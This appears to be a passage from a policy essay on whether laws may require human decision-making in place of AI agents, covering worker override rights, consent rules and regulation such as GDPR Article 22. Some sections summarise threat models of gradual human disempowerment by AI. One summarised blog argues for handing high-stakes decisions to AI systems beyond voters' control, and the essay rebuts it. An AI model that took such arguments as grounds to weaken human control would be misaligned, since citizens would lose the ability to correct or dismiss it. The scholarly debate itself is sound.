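Another problem with treating competitive pressure as cancelling consent is that it would make many ordinary business decisions involuntary. Competition also makes the owner accept cards, open on Sundays and buy a delivery van. If he did none of this voluntarily, it is hard to see how his lease or bank loan could be voluntary either. If courts released him from every contract he signed under such pressure, landlords would soon refuse to rent to him.

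A more modest claim is that the pressure is bad for the shop owner even though his consent is valid. Kiener warns that what counts as coercion for one purpose may not count for another. Threatening to break a man's window unless he kills a stranger wrongs him, but the threat doesn't excuse the killing. Similarly, lawmakers could have reason to relieve pressure on shop owners without treating their agreements as invalid.

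The philosopher Waheed Hussain offered one explanation of what is bad about competitive pressure. According to Franklin-Hall's *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (2025), Hussain valued markets for coordinating production efficiently, but objected that they draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgement. An owner who delegates to keep his customers may recognise this, since nobody persuaded him that agents were a good idea. But this objection applies to markets in general. Cheap imports can change how a shopkeeper works in the same way, and few people think this alone justifies banning imports.

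### Are employers requiring staff to use AI?

Of the three kinds of pressure, an employer's order looks most like coercion, so it matters how common such orders are. A few are well known. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that he expected them all to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. That August, Coinbase's chief executive Brian Armstrong said on a podcast that he had told engineers to start using AI coding tools within days, and had fired some who hadn't and had no good reason.

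Two technology companies with outspoken chief executives are weak evidence about other employers. Much larger surveys exist, but they mostly measure how many people use AI. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees between 4 and 19 February 2026 and found that 41% worked for an organisation that had integrated AI, 28% used AI at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that these figures had risen to 47%, 30% and 15% by the second quarter, and that 52% of workers used AI in their jobs at least sometimes.

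None of these figures separates people who chose to use AI from people whose employers told them to. Gallup came closer in May 2026, when 36% of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that their manager supported the team's use of it. Employees may find it awkward to refuse an enthusiastic manager, but that is different from being ordered to use AI.

Workers who don't use AI provide some indirect evidence. AlgeriaTech, a secondary source for the February survey, reports that among people who had access to AI at work and didn't use it, 46% preferred their current methods and 43% had ethical objections. These people still had jobs, so their employers probably weren't enforcing a strict requirement to use AI. But a survey of current employees misses anyone who resigned or lost a job over the issue. A better survey would ask employees whether their employer requires them to use AI,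 what would happen if they refused, and whether they may reject its output.

The last question matters because an engineer who is ordered to use AI can comply without delegating anything, by checking every line that a coding tool suggests. An order to release the tool's code unread would be an order to delegate, and we can't learn how common such orders are from surveys of how often people use AI.

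### A right to refuse

Even where employers coerce staff, the usual remedy for coercion is to stop whoever is responsible. Laws against forced marriage punish the people who force someone to marry, and leave everyone else free to marry. Similarly, if employers force staff to delegate decisions, lawmakers can give staff a right to refuse.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees, of whom 15 want to keep making certain decisions and 85 are glad to leave them to an AI agent. A ban on delegation would restrict the 85 for the sake of the 15, whereas a right to refuse would give the 15 what they want and restrict only the employer. This is the most serious problem for the coercion argument, because it applies even if all 15 are acting under duress.

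Some American legislators have proposed limited rights for workers who use AI. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, describes a group of "worker-in-command" bills, many of which would let staff reject, modify or override an AI system's output. The 2025 federal Right to Override Act would let healthcare workers override a clinical system when they judge it best for the patient. A California bill would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model.

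These are rights to reject a result, and a nurse might still have to consult the system first. That may annoy her, but she isn't delegating as long as she can overrule it. She does need protection from blame to use the right confidently. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which workers are held responsible when a system fails. Another California bill would shield healthcare workers from liability for harm caused by an AI system.

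Other bills reserve tasks for people. An Illinois nursing bill would bar AI from work including assessments, care plans and triage. This protects a nurse who wants to make those decisions, but it also stops a colleague who wants to delegate some of them. Illinois may have a good reason for the ban, since patients bear the consequences, but freeing nurses from coercion wouldn't require banning voluntary delegation.

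Employers can undermine a right to refuse without openly violating it. A hospital that can't dismiss a nurse for overriding its system might still rank her by how many patients she sees. According to Khan, an earlier version of the California infrastructure bill would have banned performance measures that pressure workers into accepting a model's recommendations. A strong right would cover pay, shifts and promotion as well as dismissal, much as British law protects workers who decline to opt out of the 48-hour limit on weekly work.

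Either the employer or the worker then has to bear the cost. If a programmer who makes every decision herself finishes four tasks while her colleagues finish five, equal pay means her employer gets 20% less work for the same money. If he pays by the task, she earns 20% less than they do. A reasonable compromise might let pay follow output but forbid any further penalty. Unless the law also covered hiring, this still wouldn't help an applicant whom an employer rejects for saying she would refuse to delegate.

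### When refusing is not enough

A right to refuse that applied to suppliers would have to require them to keep dealing with people. Some of the bills Khan describes would require businesses to "preserve the use of in-person assistance". New Jersey and New York City already require most shops to accept cash, which protects people who prefer it and leaves everyone else free to pay by card.

Such a duty becomes more expensive per person as fewer people rely on it. A telephone desk that costs a wholesaler $90,000 a year works out to $300 per shop if 300 shops use it, but $3,000 per shop if only 30 do. In the second case, the wholesaler will probably pass some of the cost on to customers who never call. The duty is easiest to justify for a supplier that shops can't replace, such as the only wholesaler in a region.

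A right to refuse doesn't protect a shop owner from competition, because he is already free to switch his AI agent off but would lose customers if he did. The law could guarantee him customers only by making people shop where they don't want to, which would restrict many more people than a ban on agents. Lawmakers could subsidise shops where humans make the decisions, or let those shops advertise this with a reliable label, but neither measure guarantees that enough customers will come.

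The coercion argument is most convincing when an employer orders workers to delegate, but a right to refuse can usually deal with that without a ban. A ban might help with competitive pressure, where such a right fails, but the argument is least convincing there. Anyone who wants to ban delegation because of competition therefore needs to show more than that some owners feel they have no choice.

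Competition can also weaken employees' rights. Suppose ten people at one firm refuse to delegate, each refusal costs the firm $15,000 a year in lost output, and nobody at its main rival refuses. The firm is $150,000 a year behind because it respected their choice. If it closes, all ten lose their jobs even though nobody ordered them to use AI.

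## May a majority forbid delegation to keep governing itself?

A citizen who owns no shop and has no objection to using AI at work may still want limits on delegation. She may fear that once AI systems make most of a country's decisions, voters won't be able to change how the country is run. Her argument for a mandate doesn't depend on anyone's taste for setting prices, or on anyone being coerced:

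1. People govern themselves only if they can understand, criticise and change the institutions that have power over them.
2. If AI systems take over enough decisions, people will lose that ability, even if nobody intends it.
3. Private people and firms hand over many of those decisions, though hardly any single handover makes a difference.
4. A people may limit private choices when it must do so to go on governing itself.

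It follows that a majority may limit private delegation. The argument isn't paternalistic, because the limit on the saver protects something she shares with every other citizen. But the second premise is a forecast, and the third may not be true of pensions or shops.

### Why a government might stop needing its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues support the second premise with a political counterpart to their economic argument. Elections are the most visible way for citizens to control a government, but the government's dependence on its citizens may matter more. Because governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, they have had reason to educate the population and extend political rights. Without that dependence, as in countries that live on oil revenue, a government can tax people lightly, ignore most of them, and spend the oil money on keeping the army and the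 elite loyal.

AI could make other governments similarly independent. If AI systems did most of the work, tax revenue would come mainly from the profits they generate, and a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens' schooling or health. Automated forces might obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers and police officers can refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens couldn't use them without another AI. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

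David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, went further in an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He argued that democracy spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had stronger armies and economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks governments would stop tolerating civil disobedience as they do now if 30% or 40% of people had no job and could spend their days blocking roads.

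Established democratic institutions can survive a government's growing independence from taxpayers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. No country has yet had a government that needs hardly anyone, so it is unknown what would happen under one.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution can make up for the failure of another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can then buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence politics, as tobacco companies did.

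A human-involvement mandate would do little to stop this process, because much of it depends on who does the work. Suppose an insurer replaces 1,000 claims clerks with AI and keeps 20 people to approve every denial. It complies with a rule like Georgia's, but 980 people have lost their wages. If each earned $50,000, the state can no longer tax $49 million a year in pay. The political argument better supports keeping human soldiers and police officers, since their ability to refuse is a check on the government.

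### Rule by algorithm

Governments may also become harder to control because nobody understands their decisions. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. Officials may adopt each system for good reasons, such as speed or accuracy, and gradually come to rely on systems they can't understand.

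He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He models this argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of rule by the knowledgeable. If good results were all that made a government legitimate, the people most likely to achieve them should rule. Estlund rejects that conclusion because a government owes the people it coerces reasons they can understand.

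Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products share a shelf. Workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He thinks citizens need to understand more than this about a system that detects tax evasion. They may know that it picks out likely evaders, but because the state can punish them, they must also be able to examine the factors it uses. Trade secrets and official secrecy often prevent this. Even programmers may find their machine-learning systems hard to explain, and each new program interacts with many older ones.

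Requiring a human to approve each audit wouldn't solve the problem if the official couldn't understand the system's reasons. But an algorithm may help an understaffed tax office catch more evasion, and a carefully designed algorithm may be less biased than the office's staff. Danaher thinks we have to weigh those gains against the loss of participation and understanding, and he doesn't conclude that governments should give up such systems.

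His argument is about public decisions and is much weaker for private ones. Customers may not understand why a supermarket charges $2.40 for soup, but they can buy soup elsewhere, and they won't be imprisoned for refusing to pay that price.

### Freedom from unchecked power

Republican political philosophy gives a reason why control over institutions might be part of freedom itself. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, asks us to imagine a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. Pettit defines domination as the ability to interfere in another's choices at will and with impunity, and the greater that ability, the greater the domination. On this view, freedom is the absence of domination, so people need some way to hold the powerful to account.

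Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this to advertising and social media algorithms. In his example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because ring advertisements on his other devices might spoil the surprise, so the algorithm has changed his behaviour without doing anything to him. Hamilton also argues that the people who run these platforms can influence elections without being accountable to voters, since the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than governments can regulate them.

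His remedy is to make algorithms and their developers accountable rather than make people decide for themselves. On this view, the saver must be able to see what her agent has done, dismiss the agent and sue its provider. A duty to approve every trade adds little to her freedom if she has these powers, and without them it won't protect her from a provider that shows her only the options it likes.

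Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automation could make people freer in the republican sense. They consider a police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects. Even if the law is fully democratic, its standard is vague, so whether he searches a particular person depends partly on his will. An automated system has no will of its own, applies criteria fixed in advance, and makes decisions that don't depend on whether anyone is polite to it.

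Their conditions are that the people's representatives must control the system, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it may consider only factors that everyone could accept as relevant. A private bank's loan algorithm would fail these conditions if the bank's customers had no such control, because it would carry out the bankers' wishes. Hamilton regards their argument as compatible with his, since both make freedom depend on accountability.

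Sparks and Jayaram don't extend this argument to highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they consider remote from their present concerns. They are also somewhat uneasy about a machine sending people to prison, even justly. A prisoner can blame a judge, who may feel the blame, but he can only complain about a machine. They suspect that a democratic community may need this kind of relationship between officials and citizens, though they aren't sure. If it does, that is a reason to keep human judges, but not human grocers, who aren't officials.

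### Public power and private affairs

A benefits officer's power to decide claims belongs to the public, and she has no personal right to use it as she likes. A law that stops her from handing it to an AI system therefore doesn't take away any of her liberty, so the liberty objection doesn't apply. But a saver who lets an AI system manage her pension is handing over her own power, and she doesn't have to justify that to the public.

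American law already restricts the delegation of public power. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law, which governs how Congress may empower expert agencies and how courts oversee them. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when delegating a question of major importance. Agencies must give their real reasons for a decision and can't replace them with better ones later. They must also normally announce proposed rules and consider the public's comments before adopting them.

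These requirements let people who know less than an agency keep some control over it. A court may be unable to judge a safety standard for a chemical plant, but it can check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. Caputo suggests similar limits on AI systems that help govern AI. For example, a system could follow clear instructions to propose when a new model needs a full risk evaluation, and an accountable human would accept or reject the proposal. He presents this as a preliminary sketch.

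The comparison with agencies may fail for AI far more capable than people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures can monitor them and take the power back. A superintelligent system might understand legislators much better than they understand it. Rost tests such a system against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct it, and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these, but Rost sees no institutional remedy when citizens can't follow the system's reasons or can't effectively contest its power. Although no such system governs anyone yet, the argument gives a majority a good reason to act now to keep final control of its own government.

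Some private companies have power that resembles the state's. If one bank provides nearly all the mortgages in a region, a family that it refuses can't easily go elsewhere. Legislators can reasonably give that family a right to be told why and to appeal. The bank's power over its customers justifies these rights, and would justify them equally if its clerks made every decision by hand.

### Harm that no single person does

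The saver can object that her own agent makes no difference to democracy. She is right, but the same is true of taxes, since no hospital closes because one person evades them. Mill, whose harm principle is her best argument, thought the law could compel people to testify in court and to bear a fair share of the common defence. So a law isn't ruled out just because each choice is harmless on its own.

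If that were enough, though, a majority could forbid almost anything. People also weaken self-government when they stop reading the news, skip public meetings or move abroad, and few of us think a majority may force them to do otherwise. Justifying a law against delegation requires evidence that the choices it restricts contribute substantially to the loss of control, and that restricting them would restore some control.

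Pensions are a hard case. Suppose 30 million savers delegate their pension investments to AI, and three companies' models end up directing 90% of the money. Those companies could influence which businesses get capital, and perhaps cast the shareholder votes. Citizens would have reason to worry about that much private power. But if the law made savers approve every trade, most would probably just tap "approve", and the same three models would still direct the money. Limiting each company's market share, or returning the votes to savers, would address the problem more directly without taking up savers' time with approvals.

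### Liberties a majority may not touch

The philosopher John Rawls gave the most influential modern account of what a majority may not take away. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that certain basic liberties have priority over economic gains and over what most people want. They include freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties such as the vote, freedom of association, the integrity of the person, and the right to hold personal property. The law may regulate these liberties so that they fit together, but it may limit one only to protect basic liberties.

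Rawls's list of basic liberties leaves out the right to own the means of production and freedom of contract as defenders of laissez-faire understand it. The supermarket chain therefore has no basic liberty to let an agent set its prices. The saver has a better claim because her pension is personal property, which Rawls protected partly to give people some independence. But she would still own her pension under a rule about how she trades, so the rule probably doesn't violate a basic liberty either.

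A majority still needs the right kind of reason for the rule. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can be expected to endorse, and that citizens should settle fundamental questions with reasons that others can accept. By that standard, a majority can argue that citizens must be able to remove their government, but not that a good life is one in which you make your own choices, because people reasonably disagree about that.

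Rawls also gives some support to the fourth premise. He thought political liberties must have roughly equal value for everyone, whatever their wealth, so he favoured limits on private money in politics. He strongly criticised *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending as violations of free speech. One donor's advertisement rarely decides an election, but enough such advertisements can leave poorer citizens with little influence. On Rawls's view, a majority may therefore restrict the spending to protect everyone's vote.

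Some of the private choices that matter most to self-government are the hardest to restrict. If millions of people let one AI system tell them what to believe and whom to vote for, that would weaken democracy far more than automating grocery prices would. But each person is exercising her freedom of thought, and the law can't stop her without attacking the liberty it is meant to protect. The law can still forbid her to let the system cast her ballot, because a vote is a share of public power. Many democracies already limit voting by proxy, and they generally forbid people to sell their votes.

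### Would AI govern better?

Some writers think people should eventually give up this control. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems could become wiser, more virtuous and faster than people, and should then make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger thinks human societies have nearly always committed grave moral errors, and that ours probably does too. AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics and change their minds for good reasons might avoid errors that we don't notice.

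Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to systems that meet six conditions:

- strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming
- skill at philosophy and a real interest in moral truth
- willingness to revise their values
- stable and consistent preferences
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question
- a record of good decisions when less is at stake, such as in running a company

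Today's systems don't meet them all. Bentham's Bulldog would generally prefer the decisions of Anthropic's Claude to those of most presidents, but considers it too inconsistent for the job.

The essay presents such a handover as compatible with liberalism, noting that voters already hand decisions to representatives. If AI systems became conscious, they might deserve political rights, and they could be numerous enough to eventually outvote us. Denying them those rights would then disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. The essay also suggests a compromise in which humans control the solar system and AI systems control the rest of the universe.

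The comparison with representatives leaves out their most important feature, which is that voters can dismiss them. Rost explains that Estlund calls the more general mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know best what a patient should eat, but this doesn't give the doctor authority to decide what the patient eats. Bentham's Bulldog replies that democratic participation may be valuable mainly for its results, and that nobody thinks uninformed people need a say in choosing cancer treatments. That is a fair point about technical questions, but when people disagree about what a society should aim for, it is much harder to agree on who the experts are or to check whether an AI system has found the right answer.

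Duvenaud would rather keep humans in control and let them choose. He argues that if the best future belongs to other kinds of minds, people who are still in charge can decide to create it. This is less reassuring if people are as morally careless as Bentham's Bulldog believes, but they could at least correct a mistake.

The essay offers limited help to someone who opposes a mandate. It warns that early efforts to prevent a handover could stop it from ever happening. But it also warns against a world run by amoral, profit-maximising AI, and calls for regulation to ensure that influential systems are virtuous. Thousands of shops that each pick the agent with the best returns aren't carrying out that plan. A majority that accepted the whole argument could still restrict delegation until better systems exist, provided it could lift the restriction later.

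### Losing power without losing out

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett questions whether a peaceful loss of relative power is bad. He compares humans to aristocrats, whose influence declined as industry grew. Because the economy was growing, individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people benefited. Humans might likewise hold a shrinking share of a much larger economy and live on their investments, as retirees do, with the law protecting their property. Barnett adds that AI systems may have interests that deserve consideration.

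Duvenaud uses the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly failed to share in the new wealth, and he believes it ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He concedes that humans might keep a small income indefinitely, but thinks they would be very vulnerable. Barnett answers that each of us is already far weaker than everyone else combined and that the law protects us anyway. But the people who uphold that law need similar protection themselves, and much more powerful AI systems might not.

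Barnett is right that a majority has no claim to a fixed share of the world's wealth or influence. A small country governs itself even though its neighbours are richer. But a majority may defend its control over its own laws and courts, which it can keep even if it loses economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this loss of influence would lead to a loss of control. If they are wrong, the democratic argument for restricting private delegation mostly disappears.

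### What can public opinion justify?

Surveys of how people want to use AI don't show what they want to forbid. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues suggests that many AI users want to keep some control over their own tasks, but a person who wants the final say over her own budget may not mind if her neighbour gives up the final say over his. The Future of Life Institute's statement calling for international action against uncontrolled superintelligence is closer to a political demand, and Rost reports more than 133,000 signatures. But because people choose whether to sign, the number of signatures is little evidence of what everyone else thinks.

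A useful poll would separate government decisions from private ones and include the cost of a mandate. Pollsters could ask whether a human should have to approve a prison sentence, then a dismissal, then a shop's prices, and whether respondents would still want the last rule if it raised grocery prices by 1%. They should also ask those who favour a rule whether they want it to bind people who disagree.

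That last question matters because the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about paternalism) distinguished personal preferences, about one's own life, from external preferences, about how others should live. He thought that counting external preferences could give some people more than their fair share of influence. If 70% of citizens want to make their own investments, they can do so, but the size of that majority doesn't justify a law making the other 30% do the same.

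A large and stable majority has a stronger claim to decide how its government works. If most citizens want a person to sentence criminals, that is a strong reason to have human judges, even if a machine would be slightly more accurate, because the courts belong to all citizens. Public opinion can also show that people want a collective-action problem solved, but whether delegation is destroying self-government is a question of fact that opinion can't settle. Nor can majority support justify restricting freedom of thought.

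Even a clear majority that votes for human oversight may not get it. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise oversight repeatedly, then abandon it because it would make their countries fall behind others. Voters would grow frustrated and look for someone who meant it. If he is right, competition might undo a national mandate just as it would undo a single shopkeeper's refusal to delegate, and a majority that wanted to keep the mandate would need agreements with other countries.

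## Could opt-in, opt-out or tiered rules protect both sides?

A legislature can regulate delegation without banning it. In the model of a hundred shops, free delegation hurts the seventy owners who like deciding, while a ban hurts the thirty who find it a burden. A better rule would let the thirty delegate without driving the seventy to do the same. The dismissed worker and the refused patient need different protection, because they aren't competing with anyone and only want a fair decision.

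Six kinds of rule try to meet one of these needs or the other.

| Design | Who stays free to delegate | Whom it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in mandate with a label | Everyone who doesn't sign up | Owners whose customers will pay for human decisions | Too few customers pay |
| Opt-out mandate | Anyone who signs a waiver | People who would rather not sign | Employers or rivals put pressure on everyone to sign |
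| Consent by the person affected | Delegators whose workers or customers agree | Third parties | People agree because they need the job or the loan |
| Tiers by stakes or firm size | Anyone deciding small matters, or small firms | Third parties in serious cases, or small firms against large ones | Firms rearrange themselves to stay below the line |
| Delegation that expires | Anyone who renews it | The delegators themselves | Renewing becomes a habit |
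| Charge for exemption | Anyone who pays | Owners who want to go on deciding | The regulator sets the wrong price |

### A label for shops run by people

An opt-in mandate binds only those who sign up to it, so the liberty objection does not apply to it. For example, a shop owner could promise to set his own prices, accept inspections and put a label in his window.

The label has to bring in enough to keep him in the scheme. If all seventy owners sign, each gets 108, but any of them could leave, delegate and get 121. The label must therefore be worth at least 13 a year to each shop, or $13 per customer at the earlier figures of $1,000 per unit and a thousand customers per shop. The first owner to sign needs about 20 from the label, because while everyone else delegates, he gets about 80 by deciding for himself and 100 by delegating.

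Nobody knows whether customers would pay that. Many pay extra for organic vegetables, which they can't tell from ordinary ones by looking, so a label can work if good inspectors check it. But a customer may want a person to bake the bread without caring whether a person sets its price. A label might work better where people already care who makes the decision. A school, for example, could promise that teachers mark the essays.

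An opt-in rule suits the saver well, since she has no competitors to worry about. If she fears she will drift into leaving everything to an agent, she could ask her broker to require her approval for each trade, and the law could hold the broker to that request for a year. Britain has a similar scheme for gambling, called GAMSTOP, which restricts only the people who register. They lose access to licensed gambling websites for a period they choose, from six months to five years, and can't cancel early.

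The worker gets nothing from an opt-in mandate. An employer who wants to dismiss staff without looking at their cases won't sign up.

### The British opt-out from the 48-hour week

An opt-out mandate applies to everyone who has not formally declined it. Britain has had one for working hours since 1998. The law limits the average working week to 48 hours, but workers may waive the limit in writing. They can cancel the waiver with seven days' notice, or up to three months' if they agreed to that. Employers may not punish workers for refusing to sign. In principle, this compromise protects workers who want shorter hours and lets others work longer.

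Many employers turned the waiver into routine paperwork. When the European Commission reviewed the opt-out in 2003, it cited an estimate by the CBI, the British employers' federation, that about a third of workers had signed. Only about 16% worked more than 48 hours, so at least half of those who had signed were waiving a limit they didn't exceed. The Commission also noted that employers often presented the waiver together with the job contract, which made it doubtful that workers consented freely. In polling for the Trades Union Congress, a sizeable minority of signers said they had been given no choice. These figures are more than twenty years old, and they date from a time when unions were campaigning to abolish the opt-out and employers were campaigning to keep it.

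Most workers who signed forms waiving a limit on their hours may not have been coerced. Someone who never expects to work fifty hours has little reason to refuse, and some workers wanted the overtime pay. But when an employer collects signatures in bulk, a signature is no longer good evidence of what the worker wants. If workers could waive human review of dismissals, employers would probably put the waiver in the fine print of their standard contracts. California's SB 947 avoids this by not letting individual workers waive the review.

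In 2008, EU governments agreed on a draft that would have tightened the opt-out. It would have voided any waiver that a worker signed at the same time as his contract or in his first four weeks, and a valid waiver would have expired after a year unless he renewed it. The European Parliament wanted to end the opt-out altogether, the talks collapsed in 2009, and Britain never tried the stricter rules.

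Competing shop owners would opt out even if nobody handed them the form. If an exemption is free, each of the seventy gains 13 by claiming it when only the thirty have done so, and the gain rises towards 20 as others follow. All hundred owners therefore claim it and end up with 100 each, as they would with no law.

Tedious paperwork would slow this down, but it would also burden the owners who claim the exemption. Suppose the forms and waiting were a burden equal to 25 a year for each owner who applied. The seventy would not apply, and would get 108. The thirty would apply and get 96, which is less than they get without any law, because the effort they spend on the forms benefits nobody.

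An opt-out mandate could work quite well for savers. A saver who hasn't thought about the question keeps approving her own trades, and one who wants an agent to trade for her signs a waiver once. Her neighbours' waivers don't pressure her to sign. But a broker that earns money from trades would put the waiver on its sign-up screen, as employers put theirs in the contract, so the law should require her to sign it separately, after she has opened the account.

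### Asking the person affected

A law can also leave the choice to the person the decision affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, she can still give her side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

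A bank can let an AI system refuse a loan if the applicant has agreed to this and a person will review the decision on request. This leaves the bank a good deal of freedom, but the applicant's consent may not mean much if she needs the money and every bank asks for it. European regulators similarly doubt that employees can freely consent to most of what an employer requests.

The contract exception depends on the word "necessary". On a strict reading, a bank doesn't need to automate a loan decision that a clerk could make. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle this in companies' favour in its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposal's explanation that a company may automate a decision even though a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the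 proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The redesign of Article 22 may never become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to have been dropped from an early compromise among governments. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and a summary in Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) lists no change to Article 22. The Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two sides agree, the original article applies.

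California does nearly the opposite, letting companies automate decisions unless the person objects. Its privacy rules apply from 1 January 2027 to systems that companies already use for significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services and health care. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The opt-out belongs to the applicant or patient, so the company can't use it to escape the rules the way a British worker can opt out of the 48-hour limit.

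The applicant's right to opt out is limited. A company doesn't have to honour the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified human who can change the decision. Mondaq describes further exceptions for hiring and for allocating work and pay. The hiring exception doesn't apply if the system discriminates or assesses something unrelated to the applicant's ability to do the job. Even so, jobseekers often can't refuse an automated decision. Mondaq attributes this partly to practicality, since some firms make thousands of such decisions a day.

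An invented example shows why companies would like the appeal route. A lender receives 10,000 applications a year, and each human decision costs $40. Requiring a human decision on every application would cost the lender $400,000. If applicants could opt out of the machine and 3% did, it would spend $12,000. If it offered appeals instead, and a tenth of the 2,000 people it refused appealed, it would spend $8,000. But a human hearing an appeal already knows that the machine refused the applicant, whereas one deciding from the start would have only her file.

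Either version is far less burdensome than a uniform mandate and leaves willing people alone. A consent rule would also suit the therapy client, whom Illinois forbids to choose an AI therapist. But people who don't know about the right, or are afraid to use it, get little from it. Consent also does nothing for the seventy owners, because customers who don't care how a shop sets its prices will agree to AI pricing, and a law that required rivals' consent would let any shop veto its competitor's plans.

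### Tiers by stakes and size

A tiered rule gets stricter as the stakes, the effect on third parties or the size of the delegator increases. Colorado's SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, is one example. It covers systems that materially influence consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas including jobs, lending, insurance and health care. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* lists routine operational decisions and marketing among the exclusions, so an agent that sets soup prices should fall outside the law.

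Even within those areas, a company may let the system decide first. It must give notice that it uses the system, explain any adverse outcome within 30 days, and let the person correct false data about her. If she asks, it must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

That phrase adds another tier. The first draft of the state's rules, as described by Duane Morris, required a company that declined to review a decision to prove that review would be unreasonable. The factors included the harm the decision did, whether it could be reversed, the company's size and the cost of review. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, the draft presumed that review was reasonable. A large insurer could hardly refuse to reconsider a cancer patient's cover under those rules, while a café with five employees might not have to reconsider an applicant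 for weekend shifts.

The state revised the draft in October and adopted final rules in November. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the final rules also specify when a company may decline a review. SB 26-189 is milder than the 2024 law it replaced, which never took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that legislators dropped the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination and the annual impact assessments.

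Even this compromise has met federal opposition. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. Under a court order that both sides requested, Colorado's attorney general can't act on violations of either law that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request. As Legal 500 points out, the order does not invalidate the law. Companies must still comply from 1 January, but the state may be unable to punish early violations.

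The EU's AI Act sorts uses by risk and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Amendments have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product.

Tiers based on stakes address much of the liberty objection, because they leave the saver and most shops alone and focus on decisions that could badly hurt somebody else. Tiers based on business size are harder to justify, because a worker who loses his job at a five-person shop loses as much as one who loses it at a supermarket. The small shop may be less able to afford a reviewer, but it also dismisses fewer people.

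Size matters more if the aim is to limit competitive pressure. A rule that bound only large chains would help a shopkeeper compete with a supermarket, but not with a shop of the same size next door that has bought an AI agent. In the model, all hundred shops are the same size, so a size threshold would bind all of them or none.

Any threshold also gives firms a reason to stay just below it. French firms cluster just under fifty employees because several extra labour duties begin at fifty. Headcount is an especially bad measure here, because AI lets very few people make many decisions. A two-person company could run the pricing for all hundred shops. It would be better to count the people affected by a company's decisions.

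### Permission that runs out

Lawmakers could let anyone delegate for a year at a time. The agent would then stop unless its user reviewed what it had done and switched it back on. This fits Mill's argument that people judge their interests best from recent experience, and it gives people who have gradually come to rely on an agent a chance to notice.

If renewing takes the saver half an hour and she values her time at $30 an hour, it costs her $15 a year, compared with the $330 a ban cost her in the earlier example. But she may renew without thinking, as people renew insurance, and a provider would make that as easy as possible. The law could require the renewal screen to show her results next to those of a cheap index fund, which might at least make her hesitate.

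For the shops, an expiry date normally changes nothing. When an owner's permission runs out, his rivals are still delegating, so he renews.

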